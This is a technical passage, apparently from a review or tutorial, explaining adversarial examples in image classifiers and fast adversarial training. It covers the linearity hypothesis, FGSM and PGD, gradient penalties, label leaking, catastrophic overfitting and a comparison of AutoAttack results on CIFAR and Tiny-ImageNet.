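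| Pixels per edge | No weight decay, no batch norm | No weight decay, batch norm | Weight decay, no batch norm | Weight decay, batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not given | not given |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Galloway and colleagues conclude that input size and vulnerability have no inherent relationship. Their results support this, but mainly because of weight decay. Removing batch normalization made the networks much more robust at every size, yet without weight decay their accuracy still fell from 66.7% to 47.6% as the images grew. The strength of the weight decay also had to suit each image size, and the experiment used small networks and a simple dataset. It shows that the trend is avoidable, but not that weight decay would remove it from a large ImageNet network.

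### The evidence from transfer and from RBF networks

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why different networks make the same mistakes. If a perturbation works because of its direction, it should work on any model with similar weights. They proposed that neural networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier learned from that data.

To test this, they generated adversarial MNIST digits on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a softmax regression and an RBF network. They looked at the digits that fooled the maxout network and counted how often each shallow model chose the same wrong class. The softmax model did so 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Some of that difference arises because the models make different numbers of mistakes. When both models in a pair were wrong, the agreement was:

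| Pair of models | Same wrong class |
|---|---|
| maxout and softmax regression | 84.6% |
| maxout and RBF network | 54.3% |
| softmax regression and RBF network | 53.6% |

Two models that each assigned one of the nine wrong digits at random would give the same digit about 11% of the time. The deep maxout network gave the same wrong digit as a linear classifier far more often, which fits the idea that perturbations in the same directions cause both to misclassify.

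The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Some digits, such as 4 and 9, are easily confused, so any two models trained on MNIST should agree more often than chance. This could also explain why the RBF network agreed with the others more than half the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that it too behaves partly linearly. They also perturbed the images with sign steps, which are especially likely to reveal a linear component. They acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes. Transfer between large networks can also be much less reliable, as the earlier results for Inception v3 and v4 show.

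RBF networks were also Goodfellow and colleagues' main example of nonlinear models that resist attack. A linear unit's response keeps growing as an input moves in the direction of its weights, even when the input no longer resembles the training data, whereas an RBF unit responds only near a stored point. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to models trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% for a maxout network, 59.8% for softmax regression and zero for the RBF network.

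This is good evidence that models built from linear units are overconfident far from their training data. It is weaker evidence about small perturbations of real images, because the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the digits under FGSM. It did so with almost no confidence, which can warn a user about the mistakes.

RBF networks differ from ordinary networks in more than linearity. They generalize poorly, because an RBF unit does not recognize a shape after any significant transformation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks from RBF and other quadratic units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training images. They suggest that being easy to train may conflict with being hard to fool.

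### A linear classifier with nothing to exploit

Tanay and Griffin argue that linearity is not sufficient to cause the vulnerability. Their counterexample uses images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 inputs. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, learns weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the right half medium gray. The critical budget, the smallest change to the pixels that can fool the classifier, is therefore about 0.5.

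They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which made some of the labels impossible to predict. A classifier that was allowed to misclassify some training images learned almost the same weights as before, but one that had to fit every training image learned very different weights, and barely visible perturbations could fool it. Both classifiers were linear and had the same number of inputs, so the difference came from overfitting.

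This rules out the strong claim that linearity and many inputs are always enough to cause the vulnerability, but not the weaker claim Goodfellow and colleagues also made, that a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

### Other explanations

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes tilts. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary towards a direction with little variation changes few labels but brings the boundary much closer to the images. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings it about six times closer to a typical image. The +2 and −2 in the duplicated example are an extreme case, because the difference between two copies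 of a pixel never varies. On MNIST, linear classifiers tilted more as Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization. They suspect that something similar happens in deep networks, but did not test any. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes this kind of tilt. Tilting is compatible with the gradient-sum criterion, since it explains how a classifier can get a large gradient sum without losing accuracy.

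Before the linear explanation, Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as rational numbers lie among the reals. A random test image would almost never fall into a pocket but would always have one nearby. Tanay and Griffin object that this does not explain why training would produce such a strange pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the sign direction away from an image and found that the wrong answers filled continuous stretches of the line, which is also hard to reconcile with tiny pockets. But even if the pocket explanation is wrong, the model need not be linear over the whole budget, and in the 2026 measurements on image encoders, the linear range was usually well below one gray level.

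Ordinary design choices may also make networks fragile. Galloway and colleagues found that batch normalization reduced robustness in several architectures. For VGG8, an eight-layer network, on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on clean images from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. Tanay and Griffin found a related effect in linear classifiers when they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance. The classifier then relied heavily on pixels near the edge of the image that rarely vary, and an attacker could change the classification without altering the digit. Rescaling can thus magnify directions that carry little information. But networks without batch normalization are vulnerable too, so batch normalization can only be a contributing cause.

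Some researchers attribute the vulnerability to the data instead of the classifier. Several proofs show that robust classification gets harder as the number of input dimensions grows, if the data are spread evenly enough, for example over two concentric spheres. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that images are not spread this way. Neighboring pixels become more alike as the resolution increases, and a sharper picture should make classification easier. Their results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images support this reply, since vulnerability rose with image size even though the images contained the same information.

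The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes two other explanations for adversarial examples. One is that they result from networks' inherent uncertainty about their predictions. The other is that decision boundaries stop moving once the network classifies the training images correctly, which can leave those images close to a boundary. The second is plausible because the slope of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network becomes confident. But training does not stop completely, and the explanation does not predict how large a perturbation an attacker would need.

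Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, blame the vulnerability on end-to-end training, which adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error at the output. They train one layer at a time instead, and control how far apart each layer places images of different classes compared with images of the same class. On MNIST and gray-scale CIFAR-10, their networks lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM than a network trained end to end. Their main comparison uses only FGSM and random noise, so it does not show how the networks would perform against a stronger attack.

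Most of these proposals can be true together. Near-linear behavior explains how small changes combine, while tilting, initialization and design choices help explain why models are so sensitive to them.

### Attacks that leave the true label alone

A perturbation can change a classifier's answer by causing a mistake or by changing what the image shows. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white example, turning the right half from black to white changes the true class. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases mathematically. They assume that a linear rule with weights v determines the true labels and that the classifier has learned weights w. A perturbation δ is "consistent" if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score v·x unchanged, which requires v·δ = 0.

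Such a perturbation has the same effect on the learned score if we subtract any multiple of v from w. The bound for linear classifiers therefore holds for w − cv with any number c, and the smallest gradient sum gives the tightest bound. For a max-norm budget, a consistent attack exists when

$$\varepsilon\,\min_c \|w - c\,v\|_1 \ge |w\cdot x|.$$

This is the gradient-sum criterion after removing the part of the weights that matches the true rule. If w is a multiple of v, the left side is zero, so no consistent attack exists, even though both rules are linear and may have any number of inputs.

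Suppose that the true weights in the four-pixel example are (2, −1, 0.5, −1), so the classifier's only error is the weight on pixel 4, which it learned as −3. The smallest remaining gradient sum is 2, at c = 1, so a consistent attack needs a budget of 0.3/2 = 0.15, compared with 0.046 for an unrestricted one. The attacker reaches the boundary by brightening pixel 4 by 0.15 and pixel 1 by 0.075. This lowers the learned score from 0.3 to zero and leaves the true score at 0.9.

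This definition requires more than preserving the label. The ordinary sign perturbation with a budget of 0.05 lowers the true score from 0.9 to 0.675, which is still positive, so the true label is unchanged and the classifier's new answer is wrong. But the perturbation does not count as consistent, because it changes the true score. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their error rate as a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. The usual error rate under attack gives an upper bound.

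They also study what happens as the number of inputs, d, grows, when the inputs are random and normally distributed. If the learned weights are spread over many inputs and differ from the true ones by a fixed proportion, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches 1 for any fixed budget. But a typical input value in this model shrinks as 1/√d, so a fixed budget becomes larger relative to the inputs. The max-norm budget at which attacks start to matter shrinks as 1/d, or as 1/√d relative to a typical input value. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same relative rate at initialization.

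More training data helps because it brings the learned weights closer to the true ones. In Vilucchio and colleagues' calculations, the error from consistent attacks fell faster with extra data than the usual error under attack did. But when the true weights are continuous, even the best possible learning method leaves some mismatch between learned and true weights after a finite amount of data, so some consistent attacks remain. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, a classifier is more vulnerable when this mismatch lies in the low-variance directions, as the boundary-tilting explanation would suggest.

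## Training a model against sign perturbations

An obvious defense against sign perturbations is to train on them. For a linear classifier, we can write down the loss under the worst perturbation and minimize it directly. For a deep network, training on sign perturbations with a small budget amounts to penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to the input. At larger budgets, this training sometimes produces a network that resists FGSM but almost no other attacks.

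### Adversarial logistic regression

Give each image a label y of +1 or −1. A logistic regression model is right when y(w·x + b) is positive, and this product is its logit gap. The sign perturbation lowers the gap by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation within the budget can achieve, so the worst-case loss is

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b))\big).$$

Adversarial logistic regression minimizes the average of this loss over the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, but the formula in their paper has y outside the brackets:

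$$\log\big(1 + \exp(y(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w\cdot x - b))\big).$$

The two formulas agree when y is +1. When y is −1, the printed one subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it, so the attack appears to help the classifier. The four-pixel classifier has a gradient sum of 6.5. For an image with a score of −0.3 and a label of −1, the worst perturbation within a budget of 0.05 raises the loss from 0.554 to 0.706, but the printed formula gives 0.429. Training on that formula would reward large weights for every image in that class. This looks like a notation error, because the paper gives the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), which is true only for y = +1, and its discussion fits the correct formula.

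The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, where λ is a constant. But in the worst-case loss the term sits inside the logarithm. Suppose ‖w‖₁ grows slightly while the gap on the clean image stays the same. Weight decay always raises the loss at the rate λ. The worst-case loss rises at the rate εq, where q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class after the attack:

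| Gap after the worst perturbation | q | Rate at which the loss rises with ‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.982ε |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5ε |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018ε |

Once the model classifies a perturbed image correctly by a wide margin, that image has almost no further shrinking effect on the weights. Weight decay keeps shrinking them regardless of the margin, so Goodfellow and colleagues call it more "worst case" than adversarial training. If a model is too simple to fit its data, the effect of adversarial training doesn't fade in this way, and it makes the underfitting worse.

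Goodfellow and colleagues found a large practical difference between training on sign perturbations and using ℓ1 weight decay on MNIST. A maxout network trained well on sign perturbations with a budget of 0.25. When they applied ℓ1 weight decay to the network's first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the error on the training images above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve it. The budget and the coefficient are not directly comparable, since the budget acts on the whole network's response and the decay acts only on one layer's weights.

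### Half clean images, half FGSM images

A deep network has no such closed formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM step:

$$\tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12 L\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))\big).$$

They recomputed the perturbations throughout training, so the network always faced attacks on its current weights. To first order, the second loss is L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁. The average is therefore

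$$L(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_1.$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this equivalence for perturbations bounded in any norm, with the dual norm of the gradient as the penalty. If every training image were an FGSM image, the weight on the penalty would double to ε. The penalty gets smaller as the network becomes confident, because the loss gradient shrinks.

Goodfellow and colleagues worried that this training cannot account for how the attacker will react to a change in the weights, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. They tried differentiable perturbations, such as small rotations of the image, but these helped less. To first order, ignoring the attacker's reaction does not change the training gradient, because differentiating a sum of absolute values also holds the signs fixed.

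In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, networks trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images had nearly the same average gradient, accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained with the matching penalty, over a range of strengths. The same was true for Euclidean perturbations. But the proof covers only small budgets. At larger ones, a network can lower its loss on the FGSM image without shrinking its gradient, by curving the loss between the clean image and the perturbed one.

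### The MNIST results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect of this training on a maxout network. As controls, they trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same maximum size:

| Training images | Error under FGSM, budget 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| noise of +ε or −ε at every pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
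| half clean, half FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training with random noise hardly helped, as the linear argument predicts. Kurakin and colleagues got the same result on ImageNet. Under FGSM with a budget of 8 gray levels, networks trained with two kinds of random noise had accuracies of 35.0% and 34.4%, slightly below the 37.9% of an ordinary network.

On MNIST, the training also protected the new network against perturbations made on another model. Perturbations made on the original network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the new one, while those made on the new network caused 40.9% on the original. These attacks take only a single step, so the worst perturbations would cause an error rate of at least 17.9%.

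The training also reduced the error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. Five runs had an average error of 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training instead reduced accuracy on clean images, usually by less than one percentage point. They suggest that it acts as a regularizer, which helps when a network overfits a small dataset but reduces accuracy when the network already underfits a large one.

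### Penalizing the gradient sum on natural images

If FGSM training is a gradient penalty in disguise, we could apply the penalty and skip the attacked images. Earlier attempts had not been competitive on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close to adversarial training with the objective

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_1.$$

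Here ε is 4/255, and σ is the standard deviation that normalizes the pixels, so ε/σ is the budget in the units of the network's input. Relative to the clean loss, the penalty has a weight of 1.5ε, three times as much as in half-and-half training. They applied it to a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
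|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| gradient penalty, natural images only | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the budget both methods used, training with the penalty gives robust accuracy 4.5 percentage points below that of PGD training. This is 92% of PGD training's robust accuracy, with 63% of the computing time per batch. The shortfall grows with the budget, as we should expect from a method that uses only gradients at the clean image. Under 100-step PGD, the shortfall stayed below ten points at every budget up to 32/255.

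Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to ReLU units. They replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with smooth units called GELUs and applied the penalty to both versions. The ReLU version lost much of its clean accuracy and gained hardly any robustness. The GELU version came very close to an adversarially trained copy. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps from one linear region to the next, so it may be small at the image but large a short distance away.

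They also measured the gradient sum of the loss in existing models. It averaged 3,892 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained model, the average was 11 on images where ten-step PGD failed and 76 on images where it succeeded. Some of that difference must come from confidence, since the loss gradient is larger on images the network classifies with low confidence, and those images also tend to have small logit gaps.

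In 2025 You and Lee derived a training loss that contains a cheaper relative of this penalty. Write z for the logits of the clean image and z′ for those of the perturbed one. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits with limited curvature, so

$$L(z') \le L(z) + (z' - z)\cdot\nabla_z L(z) + \tfrac14\|z' - z\|_2^2.$$

For an FGSM perturbation, the middle term is approximately ε times the gradient sum of the loss. You and Lee compute it from the logits, without backpropagating through a gradient. The last term accounts for the curvature that linearization omits. In the earlier logistic example, with a score of 4 and a shift of 5, the linearized loss was 0.108 and the true loss was 1.31. If the two logits move by equal amounts, the bound is 3.23, which overestimates the true loss. One version of You and Lee's training therefore starts with the bound and gradually replaces it with the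 ordinary loss on attacked images. The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack finds, so it does not cover a worse one that FGSM misses.

### Label leaking

A network may classify FGSM images accurately because it has become less sensitive to perturbations, or only because it has learned to recognize FGSM. The ImageNet network that classified FGSM images better than clean ones had only learned to recognize FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as "leaked" when the network correctly classifies an image perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the same image perturbed without using it.

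"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" revisits the 2014 MNIST network and finds that it leaked labels too. The number of leaked labels peaked at 79 of the 10,000 test digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. For most budgets, FGSM still caused many more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leakage.

Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which do not depend on the true label. But the network trained this way was still not robust. Under repeated small steps away from the true label, with a budget of 8 gray levels, it scored 23.5%, slightly worse than the 26.4% of an ordinary network, so label leaking can't be the whole explanation for misleading FGSM results.

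### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also pass an FGSM test by bending its loss. Suppose that a sign step of size t changes an image's logit gap to

$$g(t) = 0.2 - 10t + 110t^2.$$

| Step size | 0 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.200 | 0.044 | −0.027 | 0.104 |

If training always uses a step of 0.08, the network correctly classifies an image attacked with that step, but a smaller step in the same direction causes an error.

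In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a network trained with FGSM at 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM steps of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting". Ten years earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly noticed that their networks became robust only to the budget used in training, and they recommended a random budget for each image. Random budgets are not sufficient by themselves, since their networks still failed against repeated steps.

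The loss of robustness can be sudden. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed it in a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single step had been a good substitute for the multi-step attack.

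The most detailed record comes from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and the network went on classifying FGSM images correctly. In a repeat of the training, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves:

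| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training perturbation and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Someone who watched only clean and FGSM accuracy would think training was going well. A weak multi-step test could mislead them too, because the network's accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%.

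About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median, and the first to fail tended to have the smallest logit gaps. The images failed in a similar order in a second training run.

### What the collapse does to the criterion

The gradient-sum criterion uses the slopes at the clean image for the whole budget. To test how well those slopes hold, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the average cosine between the loss gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so the two gradients became nearly perpendicular on average. Perpendicular gradients differ by at least the length of either one, so the change in the slopes is about as large as the slopes or larger, and the error in the linear prediction can be as large as the prediction.

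Pan's cosines show the same breakdown when converted to sign agreement. If both attacks moved every pixel by the full budget, a cosine of 0.82 would mean that they moved 91% of the pixels in the same direction, and a cosine of zero would mean 50%. In a linear classifier with weights of equal magnitude, a perturbation that matched the harmful signs at half the pixels would not change the score. The linearization at the clean image therefore predicts that PGD's perturbation is nearly harmless, but the perturbation causes an error on most images.

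After the collapse, the criterion no longer identifies the harmful direction, and its estimate of the critical budget can be too low or too high. In the example with the dip, the estimate is 0.2/10 = 0.02, and the sign step first causes an error at about 0.030. The criterion correctly warns that a small perturbation can cause an error, which FGSM at 0.08 misses. On another image, the gradient sum could be so small that the estimate exceeds the true critical budget. Neither Pan nor Andriushchenko and Flammarion report gradient sums of logit gaps, so we don't know whether the estimate is more often too low or too high.

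### Random starts, and why they help

Wong and colleagues proposed a simple remedy. Before the FGSM step, they moved each pixel by a random amount within the budget, and afterwards they clipped the total change to the budget. They tested the networks with 50-step PGD from ten starts at 8/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| the same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
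| random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training with a random start took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. FGSM alone always moves pixels by the full ε, while adding a random start also produces smaller changes.

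Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained on PGD perturbations after pushing every pixel's change out to +ε or −ε, which removes the smaller changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, about the same as the 50.48% from ordinary PGD training. They argue instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. With a step of size α from a random start and d pixel values, its Euclidean length is at most about

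$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

For a step of 10/255 and a budget of 8/255, this length equals that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with that plain step and early stopping gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The formula also accounts for the failure at a step of 16/255, where α is twice ε and the length is ε√d, the same as for full-size FGSM. Both results favor shorter length over variety as the explanation for the random start's benefit, because linearization is more accurate over shorter distances.

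Shorter steps only postpone the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the collapse moved from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023), a plain step of 4/255 prevented the collapse, but training with that step never includes perturbations at the edge of a larger budget.

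*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that a random start lets the network recover after a collapse begins. In its experiments, training with random starts failed after about 15,000 batches. Plain FGSM training began to collapse several times but recovered each time after a few batches of PGD. This shows that an early collapse can be reversed without randomness. The recovery explanation does not conflict with the one based on length.

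### Keeping the gradient aligned

If the collapse comes from bending the loss within the budget, a penalty on bending should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a term that grows as the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random nearby point turn away from each other:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla L(x), \nabla L(x + \eta)\big).$$

The term depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so it does not push the gradient sum down. FGSM training with this term did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, though it took about three times as long. Restoring alignment removed the failure, which supports the view that misalignment helps cause it.

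Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found the cause of the bending in a small network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. During the collapse, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and its weights grew far larger than the others'. When they set that filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters that caused the bending.

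Teymourian and colleagues measure the bending by the cosine between the gradient used to make the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. Backpropagation yields the second gradient with almost no extra computation while updating the weights. In one run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let g be the first gradient and g′ the second. The slope of the loss along the sign step is ‖g‖₁, the gradient sum, at the start and sign(g)·g′ at the end. Call the ratio of the second to the first v. If the loss is linear, v is 1. If it is quadratic and the step had size α₀, the slope reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at a step of

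$$\frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}.$$

For a step of 8/255 and v = 0.5, the peak is at 16/255. For v = −1, it is at 4/255, so the full step goes twice as far as it should. SORA keeps a running average of v, computes the peak, caps it, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the capped value. Teymourian and colleagues report that this prevented the collapse on all their datasets and architectures with a single set of hyperparameters. This result fits both the curvature explanation and their claim that fixed step sizes are harmful, because SORA adapts the step to the curvature and also randomizes it.

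### The backdoor account

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a particular label. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, and the network learns to predict the label from it. This extends the idea behind label leaking to the whole collapse.

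Zhao and colleagues tested this idea by adding a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, training with random starts gave a final accuracy under AutoAttack of 0.00% without the term and 14.76% with it. A second experiment drew on the resemblance between these perturbations and deliberately poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks have a few unusually large weights, and penalizing these weights prevented the collapse in all three runs. The same penalty helped a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with added class-specific patterns. At a pattern size of 4/255, it raised accuracy on clean images from 17.50% to 86.71%. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.57%.

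The poisoned-data result is decent evidence for a shared mechanism when the patterns are weak, but other measurements fit less well. Zhao and colleagues found that FGSM's perturbations within a class were less alike than PGD's, whereas they should be more alike if FGSM gave every image of a class the same trigger. The network's predictions on the FGSM perturbations did become more uniform. We would also expect the weight penalty to succeed based on the single-filter experiment, where one filter with very large weights caused the bending and no backdoor was needed to explain it.

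Zhao and colleagues' comparison also raises doubts about GradAlign, which collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used it successfully against perturbations twice as large, but with a different training schedule, and Teymourian and colleagues complain that many of these methods need retuning for each new setting. Preserving alignment may still be the right goal, even if a penalty of a given strength does not always achieve it.

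### Resetting to averaged weights

To find out why training does not repair the damage, Pan compared the network's current weights with a running average of its recent weights. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the training loss is nearly flat along this path, gradient descent does little to move the weights back. This explains why the collapse persists but not why the loss bends in the first place, so it is compatible with the accounts based on curvature and on triggers.

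Pan replaces the weights with their average whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images drops more than 8 percentage points below its best value. In healthy runs, accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points, while in the first bad epoch of a collapse it always dropped by at least 9.6. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without any detection, gave 49.99%, which supports the claim that the recovery comes from the average itself.

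The reset does not keep plain FGSM training from collapsing, because the average eventually drifts in that case too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a training method that penalizes differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, that method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them, although four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

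### The latest AutoAttack results

Pan compares the method with published results from a benchmark of 21 adversarial training methods. All use a budget of 8/255, and each network is the version from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on validation images. That is why plain FGSM training does not score zero. These are some of the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
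|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* introduces FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. NuAT penalizes differences between clean and perturbed logits across a whole batch. LIET, from 2025, is designed to eliminate label information, so its strong results somewhat support the idea that networks predict labels from perturbations.

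The best single-step methods now match PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceed it on the two harder datasets. Pan's method takes about half as long as PGD training. Averaging the weights alone adds about six percentage points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, far more than the differences among the leading single-step methods. The resets explain little of Pan's lead, since they happened in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on the other two datasets. On those two, the gain comes from the logit penalties, whose strength Pan had to retune for each dataset.

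The problem is much harder at a perturbation size of 16/255. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained with their weight penalty had 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training when the training attacks started from random points, and 22.21% when they started from a running average of earlier perturbations. An earlier method that aligns the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images reached a similar 22.40%.
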